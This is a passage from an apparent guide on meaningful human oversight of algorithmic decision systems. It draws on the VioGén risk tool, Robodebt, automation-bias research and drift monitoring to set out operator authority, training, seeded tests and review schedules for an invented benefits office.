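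Some organisations allow overrides in only one direction. Spanish police officers who assess the risk of domestic violence can raise the computed risk level but not lower it. DWP's case managers, by contrast, can both add and remove an urgent flag.

### How VioGén works

Spain's Interior Ministry launched VioGén in 2007 to help police estimate whether a man who has abused his partner or former partner will attack her again. By January 2025 police had used it to carry out more than 7.1 million risk assessments for over 831,500 women, according to the ministry's Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad (2025), which sets the rules for its use.

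When a woman reports violence, an officer fills in a form about the attack, the man and her circumstances. The software multiplies the answers by fixed weights and adds them up. Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by an organisation that examines algorithms, gives the cut-offs for an earlier version, which researchers developed and tested with data on 3,907 victims:

| Total score | Risk level |
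|---|---|
| Up to 9.353 | Unappreciated (no particular risk found) |
| Above 9.353, up to 21.886 | Low |
| Above 21.886, up to 34.715 | Medium |
| Above 34.715, up to 45.284 | High |
| Above 45.284 | Extreme |

The level determines what the police do next. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020) reports that at the lowest levels, officers checked discreetly on the woman from time to time. At the highest, they might give her an alarm button, track the man or guard her home. Officers also send the form and the level to the prosecutors and judges who handle her case.

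Under the current rules, officers may raise the level if they know something the form's indicators don't reflect and think the woman needs better protection. This is a sound basis for an override because it relies on evidence the software lacked.

### How often officers raise the level

Sources usually report that officers leave the computed level unchanged in 95% of cases. The EDPS presents this figure as a finding of the external audit, but Eticas took it from a 2014 study by Zurita Bayona. It therefore predates the 2019 and 2025 revisions and is weak evidence of what officers do now. Eticas also cites research suggesting that officers relied on the computed level more when the Covid-19 pandemic increased their workload.

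A 95% agreement rate does not prove that officers were careless, because they would agree with the software that often if it was right 19 times out of 20 and they corrected the remaining case. Individual cases give a better idea of what can go wrong.

In February 2018 a psychologist in Castellón, whom AlgorithmWatch calls Itziar P., reported threats from her husband. She had recordings in which he said, "We will all end up dead and me in jail", and she said he had slapped their six-year-old daughter. The officer's report rated the risk as low. Partly because of that rating, a judge refused to bar the husband from seeing the children, and seven months later the husband killed them both. The officer had the authority to raise the risk level, and the threats were a good reason to do so.

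In 2022 Lobna Hemid told police in Madrid that her husband regularly punched and kicked her. An officer answered 35 yes-or-no questions, the software rated her risk as low, and the police accepted the rating. Her husband later killed her (The Star, *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her*, 2024).

Officers have also wrongly lowered a risk level. In September 2020 Spain's National Court ruled against the Interior Ministry because the Guardia Civil, a national police force, had poorly protected a woman who reported her husband. According to del Pozo Pérez (2023), the software had computed a low risk, and the officers lowered it to "unappreciated" without making further inquiries. A rule against lowering the level is meant to prevent this, but it works only if the software enforces it.

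### What a low level meant

AlgorithmWatch reports that, according to a leaked document from Spain's judicial council, 14 of the 15 women killed in 2014 after reporting their attackers (93%) had been at the software's lowest risk levels. Nearly all cases were at those levels. In 2015, by figures that Eticas reproduces, 68% of active cases were "unappreciated" and 26% were low, for a total of 94%. The share among the women killed is about what one would expect if the levels had nothing to do with who was killed.

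Fifteen deaths are too few for a firm conclusion. Police protection may also have saved some women at the higher levels, which would make the levels look less informative than they were. Even so, a "low" result should not have outweighed a recorded death threat, because the "low" level covered women in very different situations.

Eticas also examined the cases of 126 women who had gone to the police and were later killed by partners or former partners between 2009 and 2019. Of these women, 71 (56%) had no protection order. Eticas counts these as cases in which VioGén missed the danger, but judges decide on protection orders, and the ministry never gave Eticas the women's scores. The figure therefore reflects the software, the police and the courts together.

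In the audit's interviews, over 80% of the 31 women described difficulties with the questionnaire, which officers often completed while the women were still in shock. One had an anxiety attack and went to hospital. The audit reached the women through a support network, so they don't represent all users. An officer who enters wrong answers will get a wrong risk level and may see no reason to override it. At the time of the audit, about 27,000 officers worked with VioGén, but only 2,000 specialised in gender violence.

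### What the revisions changed

In 2019 the ministry added a second calculation that estimates the risk of a lethal attack and can raise the risk level automatically. The psychologist in charge of the system told AlgorithmWatch that the number of extreme cases rose and the number of high-risk cases almost doubled. The ministry had in effect given the software part of the job of raising levels, which officers had seldom done.

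A new version of the software and a new protocol followed in 2025. The protocol by the Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad, which took effect that June, changed or restated several of the interventions available to officers:

- Officers can redo the first assessment as often as necessary for up to 72 hours, replacing "don't know" answers as they gather evidence. They must complete a first version before the woman leaves the station, so she has some protection while they check.
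- In medium- and high-risk cases that the software marks as potentially lethal, officers must wait at least seven days before the first reassessment. This prevents the level from falling too quickly.
- If the required protection is more than an officer can arrange, the officer must tell someone who can assign the staff and equipment, and log the problem in VioGén.
- A new complaint against the same man, or a breach of a court order, reopens a closed case and requires a fresh assessment. Complex cases also go through a period of supervision before police close them.

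The protocol also abolished the "unappreciated" level, which had seemed to imply to women that they faced no risk. In February 2025, 791 of the 1,956 active cases in Navarre were at that level (Ministerio de Política Territorial y Memoria Democrática, 2025). They now count as low risk and are reassessed at least every 60 days if a court order is in force and every 90 days if not. The new name offers little protection by itself, but it removes a misleading reason for officers to stop asking questions.

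Officers still can't lower the level directly. If they think it is too high, they have to wait for a reassessment, and until then the police must provide the protection that level requires. That can take officers away from other women, but the ministry evidently considers this a smaller risk than letting officers reduce protection on a hunch.

The protocol describes the officer as making the final decision, "in agreement or disagreement" with the software. Officers can raise a risk level they think is too low, but if they think it is too high, they can only record their disagreement. Martínez Garay (2025), in *Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España*, considers VioGén outside the strict definition of AI in the EU's AI Act because it does not adapt once in use. The officer's powers therefore depend mainly on the ministry's rules.

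### Advisers in Poland

Polish employment advisers also had formal power to override software, used from 2014 to 2019, that sorted job seekers into three categories of support based on information such as age, education and work history. But their workplaces gave them little chance to use this power.

According to the EDPS, advisers had too many clients and too little training, and nobody had told them clearly when or how to override a category. The software also presented its results in a way that made them hard to judge. Some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities.

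Suppose an adviser learned in conversation that a job seeker had spent two years caring for a sick parent and was now free to work. The software's data might have shown only a long gap in employment. The adviser would have had better evidence and the formal power to use it, but the manager could still have stopped the adviser from changing the job seeker's category.

If higher authorities question every override but never an acceptance, a cautious manager will forbid even correct overrides. Giving operators more time or a better screen would not solve this problem, but the authorities could change it by examining a sample of accepted categories just as closely.

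### Whose interests operators serve

Operators with the power to intervene may still use it to serve their employer. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment on hiring and lending, the professionals tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. According to the EDPS, they did so even when nobody had stated those interests.

This means that authority to override won't make decisions fairer if operators believe their employer has other priorities. The professionals didn't necessarily want to discriminate. They may have thought their job was simply to choose the most profitable borrower.

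If managers in the benefits office praise the money saved by stopping payments but never mention the people who received what they were owed, caseworkers could reasonably conclude that upholding a flag is the safer choice. The office should define the job as paying the correct amount, and report wrongly stopped payments alongside irregular claims caught.

### When targets discourage overrides

Targets can make a formal review ineffective, as Australia's Robodebt scheme shows. The scheme set targets for the volume of debt notices. Employees in theory had the power and understanding to override the notices, the EDPS writes, but anyone who stopped to check a doubtful debt would fall behind a colleague who sent it out.

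A target for agreement with the system could do even more damage. If the benefits office told caseworkers to clear no more than half of the month's 1,140 flags, they would have to uphold at least 570. Only 160 of the flags are right, so at least 410 people with sound claims would lose their payments that month, however carefully the caseworkers chose.

A limit on the total number of overrides applies to correct overrides as well as wrongful ones. Managers may still have good reason to want fewer overrides, since wrongful ones also cause harm. If they suspect that caseworkers are clearing flags carelessly, they should check a sample of the cleared claims.

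### Blame without power

Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for an operator who takes the blame for a system they barely control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's analogy, the operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

The EDPS gives the example of "pilot error", a label that can hide poor training, bad cockpit design or pressure from an airline. It argues that after a controller misses a critical alert, investigators should ask why the controller had so many alerts to deal with and whether the procedures were good enough. An operator with plenty of time, clear evidence and full authority can still be negligent, but investigators who examine only the operator's conduct won't find out whether those conditions existed.

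Fear of blame can also discourage operators from using their power to intervene. In *El Estado algorítmico y la abdicación del criterio humano*, Martínez Cristóbal (2026) argues that public employees who contradict a system must justify themselves to their superiors and will bear the blame alone if the decision turns out badly. If they follow the system and it causes harm, the organisation can treat the harm as a fault in the protocol or a statistical error, so following the system is safer for their careers.

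This account of incentives is plausible, but Martínez Cristóbal bases it on legal and organisational theory and did not measure how officials behave. It also does not fully fit VioGén. One of Martínez Cristóbal's examples is an official who lowers an abuser's alert level before another attack, but VioGén officers may only raise the level. Fear of blame should make them raise it often, since an officer is much more likely to get into trouble for giving a woman too little protection than too much. Yet the 2014 figure suggests that they seldom did. Trust in the software, heavy workloads or a shortage of police to provide extra protection may explain this better.

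Some overseers are responsible in name but have no power to intervene. In 2020 England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to set grades, and about 40% of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the EDPS notes that the group could not change how Ofqual applied the algorithm. Adding more experts to the group would therefore not have changed the grades.

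### The case against wide discretion

The strongest objection to giving operators more discretion is that they can make decisions worse. Levitina (2024) points out in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* that human reviewers may lack knowledge, trust a system too much or too little, and have biases of their own. Two people with the same facts may then get different decisions because different officials reviewed their cases.

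In Eticas's interviews, one migrant woman said that police refused her complaint and told her to go back to her country. She travelled to another city, where officers treated her well and VioGén rated her risk as high. Another woman waited 12 hours at a police station for a new shift to arrive because the first officer had called her a liar. In both cases, the first officers' prejudice or disbelief harmed the women before VioGén had calculated their risk.

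A one-way override is a partial solution. It prevents a biased officer from reducing a woman's protection below the computed level, but the same officer can still leave a low level unchanged when it should be raised, or enter the wrong answers.

Requiring operators to record a fact that justifies each override limits their discretion but does not remove it. A caseworker could clear a flag because a payslip explains the extra income, but not because the claimant seemed honest on the phone. For decisions that could do serious harm, the office can also have two people review the same decision, which the EDPS calls the four-eyes principle.

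The second reviewer can either check the first reviewer's decision or judge the case without seeing that decision. Checking takes less work if the reviewer only has to check the reasoning, but the reviewer may simply agree. Separate judgements show more accurately how consistent caseworkers are. Having a second caseworker judge 5% of the office's flags this way would add 57 reviews a month, or 19 hours at 20 minutes each. Frequent disagreement would suggest that the office needs clearer rules or that some caseworkers are not checking the evidence.

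### Minimum conditions

European data protection guidelines consider human involvement meaningful only if the person has the authority and competence to change the decision, as Levitina explains. For the benefits office, that general requirement could translate into these conditions:

- **Time.** Caseworkers receive no more flags than they can review properly. The stricter threshold meets this condition and the original one does not. If managers want to keep the original threshold, they need more caseworkers or an explicit rule for the flags that nobody reviews.
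- **Authority over a claim.** A caseworker's correction takes effect without a manager's permission. If some decisions need a second opinion, the office names the person who gives it and sets a deadline.
- **Authority over the system.** Any caseworker can pause flags for a suspected fault until the end of the day. Someone with power to stop the whole system is on duty whenever it is running, and staff have practised the manual procedure.
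- **Protection from reprisal.** Managers set no targets for agreeing with the system, and they don't discipline anyone for an override made in good faith on recorded evidence, even if it proves wrong. They examine wrong acceptances as closely as wrong overrides. Caseworkers can report pressure to accept flags to someone outside their own chain of command.

The last condition is the hardest to verify from written policy, because a manager can discourage overrides informally. The office could survey caseworkers anonymously about whether they have ever upheld a flag they believed was wrong, and why. If several say they did so to avoid trouble, the office should not count their reviews as a safeguard until it has dealt with the cause.

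## Training operators and keeping them alert

A caseworker with the time and authority to reject a flag still has to recognise a wrong one. Ordinary benefits work doesn't teach caseworkers that a payroll feed can make two paydays look like double income. The figures in this section assume that the invented office has adopted the stricter threshold. Each of its six caseworkers therefore gets 69 flags a month (414 in total), and about 20 of the 69 are right.

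### What to teach before the first real claim

The EDPS checklist calls for mandatory training on a system's abilities and limits, including exercises based on known failures. In the benefits office, a new caseworker needs to learn four things:

- **Purpose.** Trainees read the one-page statement of the system's limits, which covers what a flag does and does not mean.
- **Figures.** At the stricter threshold, about 29 of every 100 flags are right, and the system misses 40 of every 100 irregular claims.
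- **Known failures.** Trainees work through a real example of each failure, using the records that exposed it.
- **Intervention.** Trainees practise clearing a flag, holding a claim, referring it and pausing a class of flags on a training copy of the software.

Training examples should come in pairs. A trainee who sees only a claim in which a woman's earnings doubled because her November wages arrived early might learn to clear every claim with doubled earnings. The office could pair it with a claim that has the same figures but whose second payslip shows unreported overtime, so that the trainee learns to check the payslip instead of memorising an answer.

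No one can remember every failure, so the office has to choose which ones to teach. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, suggest two measures for a pattern of errors. Coverage is the share of all the system's errors that fit the pattern. The error ratio is the number of wrong outputs that fit the pattern divided by the number of right ones that do. Suppose 45 of the office's 294 wrong flags involve two paydays in one month, and so do five correct flags. The pattern has a coverage of about 15% and an error ratio of 9.

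The researchers, who were studying language models, considered a pattern worth teaching if its ratio was at least 0.5. That cut-off would be useless here because the office's flags have an average ratio of about 2.5, so almost any group would pass. The office should teach patterns with ratios well above its own average.

In one user study, teaching people the patterns in a model's errors made them better at predicting when it would fail, but did not make the people and the model more accurate together. Someone may know that a model is bad at a certain kind of maths problem and still be unable to solve the problem themselves. Caseworkers are in a better position if they can open a payslip and check the model's output against it.

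### Warnings are weaker than experience

The easiest training to give is a warning that the system makes mistakes. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested such a warning in three experiments with 616 people in total. Participants classified pictures of invented tissue samples by whether dark or light cells were more common. A simulated AI system gave good advice except on one kind of sample, which it always got wrong. The table shows how often people misclassified those samples while the advice was on screen.

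| Warning | Warned | Not warned | Working without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| "20% of the recommendations made by the AI are wrong" | 13% | 29% | Not tested |
| A general statement that AI can be biased and make errors | 17% | 30% | Not tested |
| The same general statement, in a repeat experiment | 32% | 35% | 4% |

Telling people the system was 80% correct had less effect than telling them it was 20% wrong, although the difference was not significant. The general warning worked once, then barely worked the next time. In the first experiment, the warnings did not make people reject more correct advice, but the task was so easy that people rarely got the samples with correct advice wrong anyway.

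Experiencing a failure during training seems to work better than only being told that failures can happen, though only for that kind of failure. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) reports an experiment with 24 engineering students, one of whom was later excluded. The students ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system with an automated aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. All were told that the aid could fail. For half, it also failed to raise an alarm for two of the ten faults during training.

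The first time the aid missed a fault in the test, 80% of the students who had only heard about failures missed it too, compared with 18% of those who had experienced them. The groups were almost equal on the second missed fault, because by then everyone had experienced a failure. But when the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, 74% of the students followed it, with no difference between the groups. A fifth of those who followed it had looked at all the readings that proved it wrong. The benefits office should therefore let trainees experience both wrong flags and missed claims.

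*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review, concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Training can still help, but longer courses don't guarantee protection. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those whose ChatGPT suggestions contained planted errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those who got error-free suggestions. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course reduced the effect of the errors.

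Operators also need to find out the correct answers. In four experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants adjusted to the quality of an assistant's advice only when the researchers told them the correct answers. Without this feedback, an assistant that had always been wrong was as persuasive as one that had always been right. Similarly, in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, medical students' ratings of the AI's influence did not indicate whether it had made them more or less accurate. AI made 65 of the 185 students more accurate and 26 less accurate, and both groups rated it as more influential than the remaining students did.

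### When training should build trust

Experienced staff may need practice at accepting correct outputs. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, asked 47 trained tutors and 48 people recruited online to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. The AI system was right 80% of the time. When participants saw only its verdict, the tutors agreed with it in 66% of the cases it got wrong, compared with 76% for the online recruits. But the tutors also rejected more correct verdicts, and their overall accuracy was lower (71% compared with 75%).

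The tutors' caution did harm because the system was usually right. The same caution would do less harm in the benefits office, where most flags are wrong. Trainers should still tell each caseworker what share of the wrong flags they cleared and what share of the correct flags they cleared by mistake.

Practising with the system can help operators judge when to rely on it. *Tool and Trainer?* (2025) describes an experiment in which novices learned to diagnose cancer with or without AI help. Those who had trained with the AI later stayed closer to its correct recommendations and departed further from its wrong ones. The second result is less certain than the first because it came from an analysis that treated the AI's output as a malignant diagnosis only when its confidence was at least 95%.

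### Why people miss rare problems

Even well-trained people are more likely to overlook something that rarely appears. In experiments by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images for a target missed it 7% of the time when it appeared in half the images and 30% of the time when it appeared in 1% of them, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Trained radiologists and American airport screeners show the same effect.

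Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. They found that when targets were rare, people required more evidence before reporting one, which is like raising the threshold of a decision system. Rarity did not consistently change people's ability to distinguish targets from other objects. According to a leading theory, people also stop searching sooner when targets are rare. The average effect may be exaggerated, because smaller studies tended to report larger effects.

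In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people looking for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of searches. They attribute most misses of rare targets to wandering attention.

In the benefits office, the risk of missing an irregular claim is greater when caseworkers check a random sample of unflagged claims, where only about one in 120 is irregular, than when they check flagged claims, where 29 in 100 are. The size of the effect may be different here, because caseworkers read a claim for 20 minutes, while searching an image takes a few seconds. A fixed list of records to open should also make it harder for caseworkers to give up early.

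Rarity can have the opposite effect when people sort cases into categories without learning the right answers. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people widened a category as examples of it became rarer. A caseworker who rarely finds a serious irregularity might start treating trivial discrepancies as serious.

### False threats at airports

Airports have long dealt with rarity by adding targets. Their method, threat image projection, works roughly like this:

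1. Software adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real bag during normal screening.
2. The screener presses a button if they see a threat.
3. If the threat was artificial, a message tells the screener so, and they can check the real bag.
4. If the screener doesn't respond in time, another message tells them that they missed an artificial threat.
5. If the screener reports a threat when the software has added none, a message tells them that too, and they treat it as possibly real.

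In 2005, Franziska Hofer and Adrian Schwaninger studied whether airports could use the resulting data to assess individual screeners. They recommended combining results over many images, using a large, representative library of threats, and allowing for each image's difficulty, since a gun is harder to recognise from some angles or in a cluttered bag. Their work was about measuring screeners, so it doesn't show that the projections improved their performance.

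Laboratory experiments give more direct evidence that extra targets can help. Caruso and colleagues describe studies in which a short period of searching with frequent targets and feedback made people more willing to report targets once they were rare again. But *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that the tendency to miss rare targets is hard to overcome, and remedies can overcorrect. In one mammography task, researchers exaggerated how many cancers participants had missed, and the participants became too willing to report cancer.

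Feedback on every case can worsen the tendency to miss rare targets. In the meta-analysis by Caruso and colleagues, this tendency was stronger in studies that gave feedback after each search. When targets are rare, most of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. Summaries after a block of searches had no clear effect, but all six estimates came from a single publication.

This creates a conflict for the benefits office, because caseworkers need to see the correct answers to learn when to trust the system. The office could give immediate feedback on seeded claims and report the outcomes of ordinary claims once a month.

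### Seeding errors in decisions about people

The EDPS checklist recommends regular tests with injected anomalies, but only where they won't harm people or operators' performance. A fake gun added to a baggage X-ray disappears from the screen when the test ends, but a fake claim added to a benefits system could stop somebody's payments, generate a letter or enter a fraud database.

A seeded claim, meaning a test claim planted among real ones, is safest when it belongs to an invented person and carries a hidden mark that stops the payment and letter systems from acting on it. The file should contain all the evidence needed for a decision, so that the caseworker doesn't try to phone an invented employer or bother a real one. The screen should reveal the test as soon as the caseworker submits a decision. Otherwise they might spend an hour following up the claim, or mention it to a colleague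 who thinks it is real.

Staff will quickly learn to recognise seeded claims that all follow one template. Altered copies of old claims are more realistic, but somebody has to remove every detail that could identify the original claimant. Even realistic tests can be dangerous if caseworkers start to assume that any startling claim is a test. The office should tell them that tests happen but not when, and require them to treat every claim as real until the screen identifies it as a test.

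If every seeded claim is irregular, caseworkers will learn to pass by upholding flags, and more people with sound claims will lose their payments. Half of the seeded flags should therefore be wrong. Managers should use misses to improve training and screens, not to punish staff, because staff who fear punishment will put their effort into spotting tests.

Giving each caseworker four seeded flags a month would add 24 reviews, which would take eight hours in total. The office could also add five irregular claims to a monthly sample of 100 unflagged claims. The sample would then contain about six irregular claims in 105, instead of perhaps one in 100, and would take 35 hours to check.

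### Judging before seeing the output

Another way to keep operators thinking is to make them judge a case before they see the system's answer. A caseworker would open a claim with the score and reasons hidden, examine the records, and enter a provisional decision and the fact it is based on. The screen would then show the system's output, and the caseworker would confirm or change the decision.

The best-known support comes from a 2021 experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues, in which 199 people chose ingredients to make meals healthier with help from a simulated AI system. Some had to choose before seeing its suggestion, some had to wait for it, and others saw it only if they asked. As a group, these designs led people to accept fewer wrong suggestions than when suggestions and explanations appeared immediately. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) notes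 that participants rated such designs less favourably.

Later results are mixed. In 2022 Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues found that veterinary radiologists who gave their own answer before seeing an AI system's were less likely to agree with the system, whether or not it was right. In the heart-sound trial, people who made their own judgment first did worse than the others once the system failed completely.

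A larger trial in 2026 found no significant difference in overall scores between physicians who used an AI before making their own assessment and those who used it afterwards. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave written cases to 70 American physicians, who used a customised version of GPT-4. Average scores were 85% for physicians who used the AI first and 82% for those who used it second, compared with 75% using conventional resources. However, the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about ten points between the two orders. On final diagnoses and next steps, physicians who saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 points higher.

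The physicians also influenced the AI. In a sample of cases, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician went first, but only 3% of the time when the AI did. An office that uses a language model should therefore have the model finish its assessment before giving it the caseworker's provisional decision.

GPT-4 on its own did about as well as the physicians who used it, so its influence usually helped. In the benefits office, most flags are wrong and caseworkers have payslips, so having them judge each claim before seeing the score is more promising. But hiding the score doesn't hide the fact that the system flagged the claim. To hide that too, the office would have to mix in some unflagged claims, much as DWP mixes control cases into the advance requests its staff review. If judging first added two minutes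 to each flag, it would take about 14 extra hours a month. The office could try it on half of the flags and compare errors in both directions before adopting it.

### A second independent reviewer

Adding a second reviewer costs far more than having the operator judge the case before seeing the system's output, but it gives the case another person's attention. The EDPS checklist recommends a second reviewer for high-stakes decisions, along with a set procedure for settling disagreements.

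Breast screening clinics have long experience of having two people read each mammogram. In a 2008 review, Paul Taylor and Henry Potts combined 17 studies that compared one reader with two. A second reader increased the number of cancers found but also the number of women called back for more tests. When clinics had a procedure for settling disagreements, two readers found more cancers than one and called back fewer women.

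The same trade-off appears in the benefits office. Caseworkers miss one irregular claim in five. Suppose they also uphold one wrong flag in ten. Each month they would uphold 125 flags, 29 of them wrongly, and clear 289, 24 of them for irregular claims. The office could have a second caseworker review either group without seeing the first decision.

| Flags reviewed again | Extra reviews | Time | Mistakes the second reviewer would correct | New mistakes the second reviewer would make |
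|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those the first caseworker cleared | 289 | 96 hours | 19 irregular claims | 27 sound claims stopped |
| Those the first caseworker upheld | 125 | 42 hours | 26 sound claims released | 19 irregular claims paid |

Always accepting the second reviewer's decision would replace many old mistakes with new ones. The supervisor has to look at the evidence behind the 45 or so disagreements in either group, which would take about 23 hours at half an hour each.

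The table's figures also hold only if the two reviewers' mistakes are independent. If both rely on the same misleading payroll figure, they will often make the same mistake. If the second reviewer caught only half of the 24 irregular claims that the first one missed, second reviews would find 12 irregular claims in 96 hours, while reviewing another 306 flags below the stricter threshold would find about 15 in 102 hours. The office might therefore catch more irregular claims by reading more flags once, but it makes sense to review upheld flags twice to protect claimants, because those decisions stop people's money.

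### Losing the skill

Operators who rely on a system may lose the ability to work without it, which would also make them worse at checking it. The most discussed evidence is a 2025 study of colonoscopy by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues. Four centres in Poland had introduced AI that points out possible polyps, but used it for only some examinations. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

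Before the introduction, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 examinations. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes this loss of skill among endoscopists as already documented, which is too strong. The study was observational, so the patients examined without AI after its introduction may have differed from those examined before. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London pointed out that the number of colonoscopies almost doubled over the same period, so heavier workloads might explain the fall. It would also be surprising if such experienced doctors lost so much skill in three months. The result justifies a controlled trial and some caution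 in the meantime.

Experiments with students offer clearer comparisons but involve people who are still learning. *The Psychology of Learning from Machines* (2026) describes a study in which students who practised with generative AI did better during practice than students who had never used it, but 17% worse in a later exam without it. *Tool and Trainer?* found, by contrast, that novices learning cancer diagnosis made better-calibrated unaided judgments after training with AI. The difference may depend on whether the AI gives learners something to compare with their own judgment or does the work for them.

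People can also learn to repeat a system's mistakes. In the last of Vicente and Matute's experiments, participants continued classifying samples after the researchers switched the AI off. Those who had used it without a warning still misclassified 24% of the samples it had always got wrong, compared with 6% of people who had never used it. Those who had used it with a warning misclassified 15%, which was not significantly different from either group.

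In the benefits office, caseworkers still open payslips and phone employers every day, so those skills are fairly safe. They no longer practise choosing which of 10,000 claims look suspicious, or noticing a problem that no software has flagged. They would need both skills if the system stopped. The EDPS checklist recommends occasionally testing operators without the system, and the monthly sample of unflagged claims provides some of this practice during ordinary work.

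### A schedule for six caseworkers

The office has 240 hours of review time a month. Reviewing 414 flags takes 138 hours, the second review of upheld flags takes 42, seeded flags take 8, and the sample of unflagged claims takes 35. That leaves 17 hours for practice and discussion, almost three for each caseworker. New caseworkers need extra time for training in their first month, so they should start with fewer flags.

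| When | What caseworkers do |
|---|---|
| Week 1 | Learn the system's purpose, figures and limits. Decide 20 closed claims without the system, then see the correct answers |
| Week 2 | Review 30 closed claims with the system's output, including missed claims and paired examples of each known failure. Predict whether each output is right before seeing the answer |
| Week 3 | Handle eight real flags, about half the normal load, while a colleague reviews each one independently. Practise holding claims and pausing flags on the training copy |
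| Week 4 | Handle a normal load, including the first seeded flags. Go over wrong acceptances and wrongful overrides with a trainer |
| Every month | Review four seeded flags and 17 or 18 claims from the unflagged sample. Discuss the mistakes as a group |
| Every three months | Spend half a day choosing and reviewing claims by the manual procedure, with the system's output hidden |
| After every update | Repeat the known-failure exercises with the new version before using it on real claims |
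| Every year | Repeat the second week's test with new claims. Managers take a refresher course as well |

The intervals are a matter of judgement, and the office should adjust them based on the results. A caseworker who passes every seeded test but struggles on the manual day needs more practice without the system. If all six caseworkers miss the same kind of seeded error, the analyst should look for a fault in the screen or the training before blaming them.

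## Watching the system's performance over time

Well-trained caseworkers can use a system for months without noticing that it is getting worse, because the decline isn't visible in any single claim. Suppose the benefits office uses its original threshold and has found the 380 hours a month it needs to review every flag. A large payroll company then changes how it reports overtime, and the office's system begins to catch 40% of irregular claims instead of 80%.

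| Each month | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | 1,140 | 1,060 |
| Right flags | 160 | 80 |
| Wrong flags | 980 | 980 |
| Precision | 14% | 7.5% |
| Irregular claims missed | 40 | 120 |
| Claims classified correctly | 89.8% | 89.0% |

The number of flags falls by only 7%, because most flags were already wrong and the system still raises those. Overall accuracy drops by less than a percentage point. But the office pays 80 more irregular claims a month without review. Caseworkers would have caught about 64 of them, so at £420 each the office loses about £27,000 a month.

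A single caseworker is unlikely to notice when correct flags fall from about six a week to three, because even when the system is working normally, a caseworker gets three or fewer about one week in eight. The doctors in the heart-sound trial faced a much steeper decline, and only six of the 48 mentioned it unprompted. The software gives no warning either. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 sources, describes "silent failures", in which a system stays online and returns valid-looking answers while their quality falls.

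### Six figures to read each week

A supervisor with no statistical training can follow six figures, each of which picks up something different.

- **Volume of flags**, as a share of the claims scored. This costs nothing and is available the same day. It exposes sudden breakdowns but, as the table shows, can barely register a serious decline.
- **Missing or unusual inputs**, such as blank payroll figures, incomes of zero and dates in the future. A failed payroll feed appears here before a caseworker opens a claim.
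- **Precision among checked flags**, meaning flags for which somebody has established the right answer.
- **Override rate**, here the share of flags that caseworkers clear. It makes sense only beside precision. If precision is steady but caseworkers suddenly clear fewer flags, their behaviour has changed, not the system's.
- **Results by group**, such as wrong flags per 100 sound claims among app-based workers and among people with steady wages.
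- **Errors in a random sample of unflagged claims**, the only one of the six that measures misses directly.

If app-based workers account for a tenth of the flags, the office gets about 26 of theirs a week. Weekly figures for so few claims will vary by chance, so the office should keep a running total for the group and judge it every three months.

### How many checked flags reveal a drop

To decide how many flags to check, the office has to settle two things: how often it will tolerate a false alarm, and how often it wants to catch a real drop. A common choice is one false alarm in 20 tests and a four-in-five chance of catching the drop. Statisticians call this a one-sided 5% test with 80% power. The number of flags is then roughly

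n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

where p₀ is the old precision, p₁ is the new one, and the two constants come from the bell curve. With a drop from 14% to 7.5%, the top line is 0.571 + 0.222 and the bottom line is 0.065. The result is about 150 flags.

The analyst checks 150 flags and counts how many are correct. The original system would average 21 correct flags, and the worse one about 11. If the analyst raises an alarm at 14 or fewer, this would happen about 6% of the time with the original system and about 84% with the worse one.

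A caseworker who gets 190 flags a month needs more than three weeks to collect 150. Together, the six caseworkers collect that many in under three days, so the office should pool their results. At the stricter threshold, the same halving of sensitivity would cut precision from 29% to 17%. About 80 flags would be enough, but the office would need four or five working days to collect them, and one caseworker would need more than a month.

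The calculation assumes that the office knows which flags were right. Caseworkers' decisions are a poor substitute for that knowledge. At the error rates used earlier, caseworkers clear one in five irregular claims and uphold one in ten wrong flags. They would therefore uphold 20% of flags before the decline and 15% after it, and the office would need about 450 flags to detect that smaller change. Establishing the correct answer for 150 flags takes the analyst less time than counting decisions on 450.

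### A control chart

A weekly test with a 5% false alarm rate produces two or three false alarms a year. Staff who investigate several and find nothing may stop investigating. Factories have used the control chart, which Walter Shewhart devised at the Bell telephone company, to deal with this problem since the 1920s. The supervisor plots one figure each week and investigates only when it leaves its usual range.

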